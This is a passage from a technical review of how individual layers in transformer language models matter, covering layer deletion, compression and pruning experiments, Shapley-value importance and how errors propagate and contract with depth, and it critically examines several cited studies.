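Lad and colleagues oversimplify when they describe the first layer as a function of the current token only, because its attention heads can also read the embeddings of earlier tokens. One could measure how much this matters by replacing the layer with a table of its average output for each token in the vocabulary. If the model still worked well, the first layer would be little more than a second embedding.

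Compressing the first layer of GPT-2 small does even more damage than one would expect from the effect of deleting it. Basu and colleagues compressed one layer at a time, keeping 5% of the weights and then applying the rank-16 approximation described earlier. The last column is calculated from the perplexities.

| Layer compressed | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
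| Layer 0 | 1,539,140 | 11.1 |
| Layers 6 to 10, one at a time | 26–29 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Layer 11 (the last) | 60 | 1.0 |

Compressing the first layer raises perplexity to thirty times that of uniform guessing, so the model must assign many of the correct tokens far less probability than uniform guessing would. Unlike a deleted layer, which outputs nothing, a badly compressed layer outputs a distorted vector that later layers then process.

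Most of the damage comes from compressing the layer's first MLP matrix, which is catastrophic even on its own. Compressing the value matrices in the same layer does almost no harm, even at the most extreme setting. The first MLP matrix's sensitivity drops sharply after layer 2. Compressing it in layer 0, 1 or 2 adds more than 1,000 to perplexity (at least 3.8 nats of loss), whereas compressing it in layer 3 or later adds less than 4 (less than 0.2 nats). Basu and colleagues found the drop in the same place at all five compression levels they tried.

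Its position differs in other models, however. In GPT-2 Medium, the same treatment gives a perplexity of 315,029 when applied to layer 0 but only 20.9 when applied to layer 1, so the drop comes after the first layer. Basu and colleagues link the fragile layers of GPT-2 small to three properties, including outputs that vary in few independent directions and activations with rare extreme values. These properties occur together, and the researchers didn't change any of them separately, so they can't tell which one is responsible.

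The size of the effect also depends heavily on how the model is compressed. Pruning all of GPT-2 small to 50% sparsity with Wanda raised perplexity on a short test text from 15.7 to 34.6. Leaving the first MLP matrix of layer 0 unpruned reduced the final perplexity only to 32.3. That matrix holds 2.8% of the weights in the layers and accounts for about 9% of the rise in loss, if the contributions roughly add up. It is therefore about three times as sensitive per weight as the average, whereas severe compression suggests a difference of five orders of magnitude.

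### Cornerstone layers

Deleting one layer at a time doesn't reveal when layers can substitute for each other. Suppose two layers do the same job, and the model scores 80% with either or both of them but 25% with neither. Deleting either one alone leaves the score at 80%, so both look unimportant, although the model needs one of them.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, were designed to divide credit in such cases. Imagine adding the layers to an empty model in random order and noting how much the score rises when each one joins. A layer's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. In the example, whichever layer joins first earns 55 points and the other earns nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 27.5. For a set $N$ of $n$ layers, where $v(S)$ is the score of the model with only the layers in $S$, the value of layer $i$ is

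$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, applied this to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which replaces each MLP with eight alternatives called experts. They counted every attention sublayer and every MLP as a separate player and used accuracy on six sets of questions as the score.

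An exact calculation is impossible because Llama 3 8B has 64 sublayers, which gives about $2^{64}$ combinations, or 18 billion billion. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed at most four sublayers at once and only considered neighbouring ones together, which cuts the number of combinations to about 250. They justify the limit of four by pointing out that a model with many layers missing guesses at random, so adding one more layer changes nothing. Considering only neighbours assumes that distant layers interact weakly. If the two redundant layers in the example are far apart, that assumption is wrong, and the blind spot remains because the method never removes both together and gives each a value near zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling may introduce bias.

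Zhang and colleagues found that a few early sublayers, which they call cornerstone layers, are credited with a disproportionate share of the model's performance. In Llama 3 8B, these are the attention sublayer of layer 0 and the MLPs of layers 0 and 1. In Llama 3 70B, they are the attention sublayer of layer 0 and the MLPs of layers 0 and 3. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also deleted single sublayers and averaged the drop in performance over tasks.

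| Model | Credit earned by the top three sublayers | Drop after deleting a cornerstone | Drop after deleting another sublayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

If all sublayers were equally important, any three would account for 4.7% of the credit in the 8B model and 1.9% in the 70B model. Importance is therefore more concentrated in the larger Llama, though two models are too few to establish a trend with size. The deletion figures probably understate the difference between sublayers, because accuracy can't fall much below chance.

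The cornerstones agree well with the results of deleting whole layers and add some detail about layer 0. Its attention sublayer matters in all three models, so both attention and the MLP help convert the embeddings. This doesn't prove that the first layer needs to read earlier tokens, because a head can also attend to its own position.

Some final sublayers receive a large share of the credit on particular tasks. In Mixtral, the last attention sublayer has 28.2% of the credit on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which is more than any other sublayer. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, it has 9.8%, well behind the experts in layers 0 and 1. Mixtral's most important sublayer therefore depends on the task.

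### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues use their profile as the starting point for a hypothesis about what layers do at different depths. They propose four stages.

| Stage | Proposed work | What deletion shows | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join pieces of words and names into units | Collapse without the first layer | Attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out what words mean in context | Little damage | Probes for word meaning |
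| Prediction ensembling | Turn meaning into candidate next tokens | Little damage | Neurons that promote tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Suppress unlikely candidates | Damage at the last layer in some models | Neurons that suppress tokens |

The deletions show a fragile start, a robust middle and an often fragile end. They don't separate the second stage from the third or show what any stage computes, so Lad and colleagues use other measurements for that.

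The evidence for detokenization is that heads in early layers attend mostly to the few tokens just before the current one, and that this preference fades with depth. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B appears to assemble words that the tokenizer has split, such as "refurbishments". The word's last token attends most strongly to its first, which doesn't happen when the tokens are unrelated. Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not whether the prediction depends on that head. Deleting the head and testing the model on split words would be stronger evidence.

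To study feature engineering, Lad and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer. Each probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input, was trained to classify whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. They also used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. The resulting probabilities stayed spread over many tokens until about halfway, so the model wasn't yet close to a prediction in the layers where the probes did best.

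A probe can find information that the model never uses, so its peak in the middle layers doesn't show that those layers are important for word meaning. The deletions suggest that no single middle layer is essential for predicting ordinary text. Both results can be true if several layers refine the same features in small steps, so that losing one step matters little.

The third stage begins where the logit lens predictions start to converge on the model's final prediction. Around there, Lad and colleagues find more and more prediction neurons, which are MLP neurons whose output weights strongly raise the scores of a small group of tokens. Prediction neurons are most common at about 85% of the model's depth. In the last few layers, they are outnumbered by suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens.

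To test whether such neurons work in groups, they trained probes to predict from 24 tokens of context whether the next token ends in "-ing". A probe that used several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than GPT-2 XL. The comparison with GPT-2 XL favours the probe, which was trained only for this task, while the model has to choose among 50,000 tokens.

Two further experiments give better support because they change the model instead of only reading from it. In the first, Lad and colleagues swapped layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B and examined their outputs. When an MLP in the second stage of the model moves one place earlier, its output is closer to the usual output of the layer it displaced than to its own usual output. From about the midpoint onwards, MLPs produce much the same output wherever they are placed. This difference is the only evidence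 from layer changes for a boundary between the second and third stages.

The second experiment ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row. Repeating a block in the later half of the model made the final predictions more confident, as we would expect if those layers sharpen predictions. More confident predictions aren't necessarily better, but benchmark scores also rose when the repeated layers were at about 80–90% of the model's depth.

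Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate and that several stages may occur in one layer. The scheme describes averages over many tokens, so a single token may follow a different path.

### Layers that matter for one ability

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama. The largest drops were 60–80% from the intact model's accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, no layer stood out this way, and the largest drops were 10–30%.

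These layers are in the region where deletion does little harm on ordinary text. Layer 23 is more than four fifths of the way through Qwen's 28 layers, while Llama's critical layers are near the middle.

Nepal and colleagues tested whether later training changes which layers are critical. They compared the base version of each model with three others: one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same layers were critical in all four versions, at every level of difficulty. This is good evidence that such training largely preserves the profile in these two models. However, the models are similar in size, and the study measured only accuracy, so it could have missed smaller changes inside the layers.

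It is less clear that the critical layers perform reasoning. Nepal and colleagues give an example that asks how long someone who reads 8 pages in 20 minutes will take to read 120 pages. Without layer 23, Qwen still plans the solution correctly and works out a speed of 0.4 pages per minute, but then divides 120 by 0.4 and gets 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also sets the problem up properly but calculates 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5. One example from each model proves little, but both errors are in arithmetic, and the steps around them are sensible.

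Differences in answer length may also exaggerate the contrast with trivia. Suppose removing one layer causes a fatal error at 0.1% of tokens and removing another causes one at 0.5%. A 200-token solution then avoids a fatal error 82% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. For a five-token answer, the figures are 99.5% and 97.5%. A modest difference between layers therefore has a large effect on long solutions and very little on short answers. Testing the models on single-step sums with short answers would help separate this effect from real specialisation.

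Nepal and colleagues deleted attention and MLP sublayers separately and found that both contribute to the damage in Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15. In Llama's layer 18, the MLP accounts for nearly all of it. So even within one model and one task, critical layers can depend on different modules.

Nepal and colleagues also looked for signs of the critical layers in the models' internal vectors. They grouped the tokens of a long mathematics prompt by similarity at each layer and compared the groups with those after the first layer. The groups changed most in layers 20 to 25 of Qwen and 13 to 18 of Llama, which include the critical layers. They changed little for a trivia prompt. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, since it uses a single prompt for each task, and a match between these changes and the critical layers doesn't show that one causes the other.

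Sentence structure affects the profile as well. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, removed one layer at a time from six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and counted how often each model still predicted the same next token at the end of a sentence. Some of their sentences come in pairs that differ only in the words joining the clauses. For example, replacing "and" with "that" in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" places the second clause inside the first instead of beside it.

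Deletions tended to change predictions more often for the nested sentences, especially in the earlier layers. Four of the six models also had a marked dip in the layers where their internal vectors vary in the largest number of independent ways. The dip came slightly later in Qwen, and in Gemma it was stronger for the sentences with "and".

Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Baroni and colleagues also compared sentences in which another clause interrupts the main one ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting") with simpler sentences, and ambiguous sentences with unambiguous ones. In all three comparisons, the models predicted the more complex version less well, but only nesting with "that" made deletions more harmful. In the other two, only the first and last layers stood out.

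### Sensitivity to a small change

Deletion is a large intervention, and one can also ask how much the prediction would change if a layer's output moved very slightly. Gradients, which training already uses to adjust the weights, answer this without removing anything. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, define the sensitivity of layer $\ell$ as

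$$S_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal{J}}{\partial Z_\ell}\right\|^2\right]$$

where $Z_\ell$ is the layer's output and $\mathcal{J}$ is the measure of the final result. They give KL divergence as an example of $\mathcal{J}$. However, KL from the intact model is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero, and the loss on actual text is a more natural choice.

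In Llama 2 7B, this sensitivity falls by several orders of magnitude from the first layers to the last. Unlike the deletion profile, it generally keeps falling with depth and shows no sign that the final layers are fragile.

The two profiles can differ because deletion removes a layer's whole output, and some layers have much larger outputs than others. The effect of a deletion is approximately the gradient multiplied by the size of the deleted output, so a layer with a gradient of 1 and an output of size 1 is about as sensitive to deletion as one with a gradient of 0.1 and an output of size 10. Lad and colleagues found that MLP outputs are largest in the final layers of all sixteen of their models, so deleting an MLP there can have a large effect even if the gradient is small.

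Some of the fall in the gradient probably comes from the normalisation before each sublayer. If the residual stream has grown tenfold, a change of fixed size has a tenth of its former effect on the next sublayer's input, and the squared gradient falls a hundredfold. A shallow layer can therefore have a much larger gradient than a deep one even if both are equally sensitive to a 1% change in the stream.

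Even so, the gradient profile is useful for deciding how much to prune in each layer. Xu and colleagues removed attention heads and MLP neurons from Llama 2 7B, taking more from layers with small gradients, which were mostly the deeper ones. With 50% pruned, perplexity rose from 6.9 to 18.2, compared with 58.8 when they pruned every layer at the same rate. At 30% the gap was much smaller, 9.7 against 11.5. Protecting the early layers therefore helps, but a simple schedule that prunes more with depth might do as well without gradients.

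## Tracing an early error through the later layers

Gradients show that in Llama 2 7B, a small change to an early layer's output moves the final result more than an equally small change to a late layer's. To trace what happens to the change along the way, which the gradients don't show, an experimenter can run the intact model and a disturbed copy on the same text and compare their residual streams after every layer.

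### Relative error and the contraction ratio

Let $h_t$ be the intact model's stream as it enters layer $t$, and let $\hat{h}_t$ be the disturbed model's. The error is the difference, $e_t = h_t - \hat{h}_t$. Its size means little by itself, because each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream. An error of norm 1 is serious in a stream of norm 2 and minor in one of norm 200. Basu and colleagues therefore track the relative error energy $V$ and its change across each layer, the contraction ratio $\rho$:

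$$V_t = \frac{\|e_t\|^2}{\|h_t\|^2}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{V_{t+1}}{V_t}$$

Both are squared quantities. A $V$ of 0.01 means that the error's norm is 10% of the stream's, and a $\rho$ of 0.25 means that this percentage halves. Writing out the two values of $V$ separates the growth of the error from the growth of the stream:

$$\rho_t = \left(\frac{\|e_{t+1}\|}{\|e_t\|}\right)^2 \Big/ \left(\frac{\|h_{t+1}\|}{\|h_t\|}\right)^2 = \frac{(\text{error growth})^2}{(\text{state growth})^2}$$

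In GPT-2 small, layer 0 multiplies the squared norm of the stream by 123 and has a $\rho$ of about 0.25. The squared error therefore grows by a factor of 0.25 × 123, or about 31, so the error's norm grows about 5.5-fold while the stream's grows about 11-fold. If the embedding has norm 10 and an error of norm 0.1, layer 0 outputs a stream of norm 111 with an error of norm 0.55. The error has grown, but it has fallen from 1% of the stream's norm to 0.5%.

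Each layer of a compressed model also adds its own error, so the measured ratio mixes new errors with old ones. Basu and colleagues get a cleaner measurement by adding noise to the embedding and tracking it through the layers.

### What normalisation contributes

A Jacobian is the matrix that converts a small change in a function's input into the resulting change in its output. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give the Jacobian of RMSNorm, leaving out its learned scale. For a stream vector $h$ with $d$ entries, it is

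$$J = \frac{1}{S}\left(I - \frac{h h^{\top}}{\|h\|^2}\right), \qquad S = \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The bracket removes the part of the error that points along $h$, because lengthening a vector doesn't change its normalised version. The factor in front divides the rest of the error by $S$, the typical size of an entry of $h$. LayerNorm does the same and also removes any part of the error that shifts all entries equally.

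Suppose an error of norm 0.1 is at right angles to the stream. Normalisation reduces it to 0.05 if the stream's entries have a typical size of 2, and to 0.005 if they have grown to 20, but increases it to 1 if they are only 0.1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) also notes that the effect depends on the size of the stream, and leaves open whether errors grow or shrink overall in trained models.

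Normalisation acts only on the copy of the stream that the sublayer reads, so it can't remove an error from the stream itself. The original error, including the part that points along $h$, continues along the residual connection. Normalisation affects only how much the sublayer adds to it. Basu and colleagues estimate that a GPT-2 sublayer can magnify an error 300 to 13,000 times in the worst direction, even with normalisation included. They conclude that relative errors shrink mainly because the stream grows faster than the errors do.

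### Adding up the errors of many layers

A pruned model introduces a new error at every layer, and each one then passes through all the layers that follow. If layer $i$ introduces an error of at most $\epsilon_i$, and a later layer $j$ multiplies errors by at most $K_j$, then

$$\|e_{\text{final}}\| \le \sum_i \epsilon_i \prod_{j>i} K_j$$

If three layers each introduce an error of 1 and can at most double the error they receive, the final error is at most 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

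The true error is usually much smaller. The sum assumes that all the errors point the same way, but if these three were at right angles to each other, the total would be $\sqrt{16+4+1}$, or about 4.6. The growth factors are a bigger problem, since each $K_j$ has to cover the worst direction. If a layer multiplies one of 768 directions by 300 and leaves the others unchanged, its worst-case factor is 300, but it magnifies a typical random error only about 11 times. Multiplying the worst-case factors across layers compounds the overestimate. Twelve layers with a factor of 300 each would give a bound of about $5 \times 10^{29}$, which is too large to be useful for a real model.

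Basu and colleagues avoid such numbers by replacing $K_j$ with the measured growth of the stream's norm. The product of that growth over all layers is about 102 in GPT-2 small and 259 in Mistral 7B. They acknowledge that this makes the formula an estimate rather than a guarantee. The estimate is too high for GPT-2's layer 0, where it has the error growing 11-fold and the actual growth is 5.5-fold. It is too low wherever $\rho$ is above one, because the error then grows faster than the stream.

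They also prove that a layer must contract relative errors if the stream grows by a factor of more than $1 + L$, where $L$ is the most that the layer's sublayers can magnify an error. For layer 0, $L$ would have to be below about 10, but they measured 300 or more, so the proof doesn't cover even their clearest case. *Flowing Through Layers* (2025) proves a stronger result, that errors shrink exponentially in absolute size if every layer pushes nearby states closer together. GPT-2's layer 0 can't meet that condition either, given the 5.5-fold growth, so for now researchers have to measure whether errors shrink.

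Small differences in $\rho$ matter in a deep model because they compound. The table shows what happens if every layer has the same ratio.

| $\rho$ in every layer | $V$ after 11 layers | 1% relative error after 11 layers | 1% relative error after 35 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 of its start | 0.56% | 0.16% |
| 1.0 | unchanged | 1% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 2.85 times its start | 1.7% | 5.3% |

### Measured profiles

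Basu and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of six models and measured $\rho$ for each transition between layers.

| Model | Transitions with $\rho$ below one | Largest $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11 of 11 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 23 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13 of 23 | 1.11 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 19 of 29 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 of 31 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 35 | 1.33 |

GPT-2 small reduces the relative error at every step, most strongly in layer 0 and again in its last layers, where $\rho$ is about 0.65. GPT-2 Medium reduces it at almost every step, but its last layer doubles $V$. Basu and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large attention output, which increases the error more than it increases the stream. In the four larger models, between a third and a half of the transitions amplify relative errors.

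These counts don't show whether an error grows or shrinks overall. In Qwen3-8B, for example, 18 transitions with a ratio of 0.9 and 17 with a ratio of 1.1 would shrink $V$ to 76% of its starting value, but slightly different ratios would make it grow. Basu and colleagues report that the largest $\rho$ also varied between 1.1 and 1.7 across runs, so the small differences between Qwen3.5, LFM2 and Mistral are probably noise.

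Jaca and colleagues disturbed the embedding of a single token in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and measured the absolute size of the resulting error. The error grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off through the middle and shrank in the last layers. They saw the same pattern in Phi-4-mini. The early growth agrees with the growth in GPT-2's layer 0, but the late decline is more than a fall in relative error, because the absolute error also shrank.

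In the middle layers, the size of the error was almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial disturbance. A single $\rho$ per layer can therefore describe small errors of different sizes, at least for one kind of disturbance. It may not work for heavy compression, which can produce errors as large as the stream itself.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) disturbed the stream in another way, by adding a chosen vector partway through the model. It found that the cosine similarity between the disturbed and intact streams rose back towards 1 over the following layers. The paper attributes this to the network actively damping the disturbance, but growth of the stream alone could have the same effect. An error of norm 1 at right angles to a stream of norm 2 gives a cosine of 0.89. If the stream grows to norm 10 and the error doesn't change, the cosine rises to 0.995. The paper also found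 that the part of the error along the injected vector shrank exponentially. This is better evidence of damping, though later layers may have turned the error towards other directions instead of removing it.

Results are less uniform when the noise is in the text itself. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) added typos, scanning errors, homophones and other surface changes to mathematics problems. At each layer, they averaged the stream over all tokens and calculated one minus the cosine between the clean and noisy averages. For a small error at right angles to the stream, this divergence is about half of $V$, so it can serve as a rough check on Basu and colleagues' measurements.

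In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, the divergence was largest in the early layers, and 21–60% of it had disappeared by the last layer. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew with depth for most kinds of noise. The growth was stronger in larger models. In Qwen2.5, the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the shallowest third for the 1.5B model, 2.9 times for the 7B and 4.1 times for the 14B. Llama showed the same trend between 1B and 8B. GPT-2 small's steady contraction is therefore not typical of transformers. The result for a given model may also depend on whether the error is random noise or a misspelled word.

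### Contraction and the fragile first layers

Basu and colleagues use contraction to explain why GPT-2's first layers are so fragile. They argue that layer 0 normally damps errors coming from the embedding. When compression damages layer 0's own MLP, the error arises after that damping, and the later layers have to absorb it.

But errors in every later layer also arise after layer 0's damping, so this can't make layer 0 worse than the others. An error in layer 0 passes through more damping layers than a later error does. If $\rho$ is 0.9 in every layer, the eleven layers after layer 0 reduce $V$ to 31% of its starting value. An error introduced in layer 6 passes through five more layers and keeps 59% of its $V$, and an error in the last layer keeps all of it. If all three errors start with the same relative size, contraction should make the first layer the safest one to damage, which is the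 opposite of what happens.

The larger models have ratios both above and below one. The argument would work if most were above one, because an earlier error would then pass through more amplifying layers. Llama 2 7B is a clear counterexample. Its layer 0 has a $\rho$ of 9.41, so it roughly triples the relative size of an error arriving from the embedding. Removing layer 0 still destroys the model, even though the layer has no damping effect for an error to miss.

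The correlations that Basu and colleagues report don't help their case. They define a downstream factor for each layer as the product of all later ratios:

$$A_t = \prod_{s>t} \rho_s$$

They then compressed one group of matrices at a time and measured how far the model's representations drifted. The rank correlation between $A_t$ and drift was −0.44. They present this as evidence that later layers scale an error by $A_t$, but if so, more amplification should go with more drift, and the correlation should be positive. A negative correlation would make sense if they had actually correlated $A_t$ with similarity, where a lower value means more drift. But $A_t$ is largest for the last layers in GPT-2 small, so compressing those layers would then cause the most drift, and the result couldn't explain why early layers are fragile.

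In GPT-2 small, $A_t$ also adds no information beyond the layer number. Every ratio is below one, so $A_t$ rises with each layer and ranks the layers in the order they run. A rank correlation uses only that order, so replacing every measured ratio with 0.9 would give the same result.

Basu and colleagues also give two incompatible definitions of the error budget, the amount of error each layer can tolerate. In one place the budget is $A_t$, which gives 54% of the tolerance to layers 8–11 and 19% to layers 0–3. In another it is $1/A_t$, which gives the early layers the most. The second definition makes more sense, since a layer can tolerate a larger error if later layers will shrink it. But the correlation between this budget and the damage from compression is +0.85, so the layers that should tolerate the most error tend to suffer the most damage. Basu and colleagues treat this correlation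 as support for the method, but note that the fragile early layers partly account for it.

Their best practical result is a pruning schedule based on $A_t$, which gave a perplexity of 20.2 with 70% of Llama 2 7B's weights removed. An established schedule, ATP, gave 20.1. However, they used ATP's results to set a constant in their formula, so the close match isn't independent evidence for the theory.

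A simpler explanation is that deleting layer 0 causes a much larger initial error. Nearly everything in the stream after layer 0 comes from that layer, so deleting it gives a $V$ of about 1. Suppose layer 6, in the middle of the model, adds a vector one fifth the size of the stream and at right angles to it. Deleting that layer gives a $V$ of 0.04. If every later layer has a $\rho$ of 0.9, the error from layer 0 ends at 0.31, even though more layers damp it, while the error from layer 6 ends at 0.02.

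Results from Mistral 7B give this explanation some support. The size of a layer's output relative to its input predicted the damage from deleting that layer, with a rank correlation of 0.48. The distance of $\rho$ from one did not predict the damage in Mistral (0.12), but it had a correlation of 0.46 in Llama 2 7B. Basu and colleagues found that layer 0's MLP uses nearly all the independent directions available to it, so in compression, the rank-16 step may also produce a larger error there than in other layers.

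The small size of the early stream matters too. An error of norm 1 has a $V$ of 0.01 in a stream of norm 10 and 0.0001 in a stream of norm 100. It might seem that contraction would cancel this disadvantage as the stream grows. Multiplying the starting $V$ by all the later ratios shows what is left at the end:

$$V_{\text{final}} = \frac{\|e_t\|^2}{\|h_{\text{final}}\|^2} \prod_{s>t} (\text{error growth in layer } s)^2$$

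The stream's growth between layer $t$ and the end cancels, so the effects of two errors that start with the same absolute size differ only by how much the later layers magnify each one. Suppose every layer multiplies the stream's norm by 1.2 and the error's norm by 1.1, which gives a $\rho$ of 0.84. An error of size 1 grows to 2.6 over ten layers but only to 1.1 over one. The earlier error therefore does more damage, even though every layer shrinks errors relative to the stream.

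So contraction and fragile early layers are compatible if compression introduces errors of similar absolute size at every depth. That is plausible for matrices with normalised inputs, because those inputs don't grow with the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the stream in Llama 3.1 70B grows rapidly with depth, while sublayer outputs seem to grow more slowly. If compression errors are roughly proportional to those outputs, they will be larger relative to the stream in the early layers.

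Basu and colleagues also suggest that an error's direction matters, because the outputs of early MLPs vary in only a few directions and later normalisation can't remove errors in those directions. But LayerNorm removes only two of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small, so it would leave almost any error in place, whichever layer it came from. Direction could still matter because later layers may ignore many of the 768 directions. Random noise spreads over all of them, while a compression error in layer 0 is more likely to lie in the directions that carry the layer's normal output, which later layers rely on. The ratios measured with random noise would then underestimate the harm from compression.

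Two other experiments suggest that early errors are more harmful than later ones, even though they have more layers in which to fade. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) pushed the residual stream off its usual path at different layers. The stream returned closer to that path, and more consistently, after a disturbance at layer 7, 15 or 23 than after one at layer 0. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), a 40-layer model named pictures while noise disrupted one layer at a time. Average accuracy was 20.2% with noise in the first layer and 71.9% with noise in the last.

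Neither experiment separates the effects of size, direction and depth. One could separate them by saving the real error that compression produces in layer 0, then adding it and a random error of the same norm at several depths. If the real error did more harm than the random one at the same depth, direction would matter. Repeating the test with errors of equal size relative to the stream would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the stream's small norm in early layers.

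### Where errors appear and where they start

Comparing two streams shows where an error has become visible, which may be far from the layer that caused it. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, ran into this when they studied how pruning affects sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that researchers train to rewrite the stream at one layer as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as words beginning with S. For a stream vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

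$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $z$ holds the strength of each feature, $\sigma$ is a non-linear function and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the total size of $z$, which keeps most features at zero.

Gupte and colleagues pruned Gemma 2 2B to 50% sparsity and tested existing autoencoders at all 26 layers, without retraining them. The table uses their averages to show how two measures changed. Explained variance is the share of the stream's variation that the autoencoder reproduces. The other is a test of whether switching off ten features still removes a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession. Unlike Wanda, SparseGPT also accounts for correlations between inputs when pruning.

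| Pruning method | Measure | Layers 0–8 | Layers 9–17 | Layers 18–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Explained variance | −6% | −11% | −13% |
| Magnitude | Removing an association | −34% | −57% | −18% |
| Wanda | Explained variance | −2% | −3% | −1% |
| Wanda | Removing an association | −13% | −21% | −4% |
| SparseGPT | Explained variance | −3% | −6% | −3% |
| SparseGPT | Removing an association | −22% | −31% | −7% |

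Gupte and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are the most vulnerable under every pruning method. The table supports this for Wanda and SparseGPT, but under magnitude pruning the late layers lose slightly more explained variance than the middle ones.

Perturbation energy, the average squared change that pruning a matrix makes to that matrix's output, was lowest in the middle layers. Gupte and colleagues therefore suspect that the damage there comes from errors accumulated in earlier layers. This would also reconcile their result with the deletion experiments, in which middle layers seem robust. Deletion measures the harm caused by removing a layer, whereas an autoencoder in a fully pruned model picks up the errors that have reached its layer.

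Accumulation alone doesn't explain why the late layers often do better, since they receive the same errors. Gupte and colleagues suggest that late layers depend less on what comes before them, but those layers read the same stream as the others. A change in $\rho$ with depth would explain it more simply. If each of twelve layers adds 1 to $V$, and $\rho$ is 1.1 in the first six and 0.7 in the last six, $V$ rises to 7.7 halfway through and falls to 3.8 by the end. Nobody has reported the ratios for Gemma 2 2B, so this is a guess, but its stream does grow a lot. The unpruned model's autoencoders have a squared error 33 times larger in the late layers than in the early ones, while explaining almost the same share of the variation.

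Gupte and colleagues also tried pruning the early layers less and the later ones more. At the same average sparsity of 50%, this lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. The improvement is consistent with the idea that early errors cause problems in later layers. A schedule that pruned the middle layers less instead would have been a useful comparison.

Labiosa and colleagues used activation patching to test more directly whether the layers where an error appears are the ones that cause it. They gave a model a noisy problem that it got wrong, replaced the stream at one layer with the stream from the clean problem, and checked whether the answer became correct. Patching worked best at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama 3 8B. In these two models, patching tended to help least at the layers where divergence was greatest, with rank correlations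 between −0.72 and −0.88. However, neighbouring layers give similar results, so they estimate that each correlation is based on only about three to five independent data points. They exclude the other three models of the main panel from this comparison because patching every layer at once corrected too few of those models' answers.

Some of the negative correlation may come from how patching works. Patching in a clean stream at layer 1 gives every later layer a clean input. A patch at layer 25 leaves the noisy keys and values in the first 25 layers, and the model continues to use them as it generates its answer. Patching therefore tends to help more in early layers, even if no early layer is especially responsible for the mistake. In Llama 3 8B, where divergence grows with depth, this effect alone would produce a negative correlation.

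Through about the first 15 layers of Phi-3.5, problems the model got wrong diverged no more than problems it got right. A difference appeared around layer 20 and was greatest in the last few layers, so the failures became visible long after the point where patching could best prevent them.

Labiosa and colleagues also trained small add-on weights, called adapters, to correct for the noise at different depths. Early and middle adapters generally made the models worse. In Qwen2.5-7B, adapters in layers 8–11 did the most harm, lowering accuracy on noisy problems by 7.8 percentage points, while adapters in the last four layers raised it by only 0.3. Labiosa and colleagues attribute the harm to the adapters disturbing every later layer, even on clean text. They found that the earliest adapters caused the largest total disturbance, but a total over all later layers is naturally larger when there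 are more of them. Accuracy also fell more with adapters slightly deeper in the network than with those in the very first layers, so the number of later layers can't be the only factor.

The size of the relative error is a poor guide to harm when comparing models. With three new kinds of typing error, the final divergence was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama 3 8B and 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama still solved 87–90% of the problems it had solved without the errors, compared with 60–72% for Phi.

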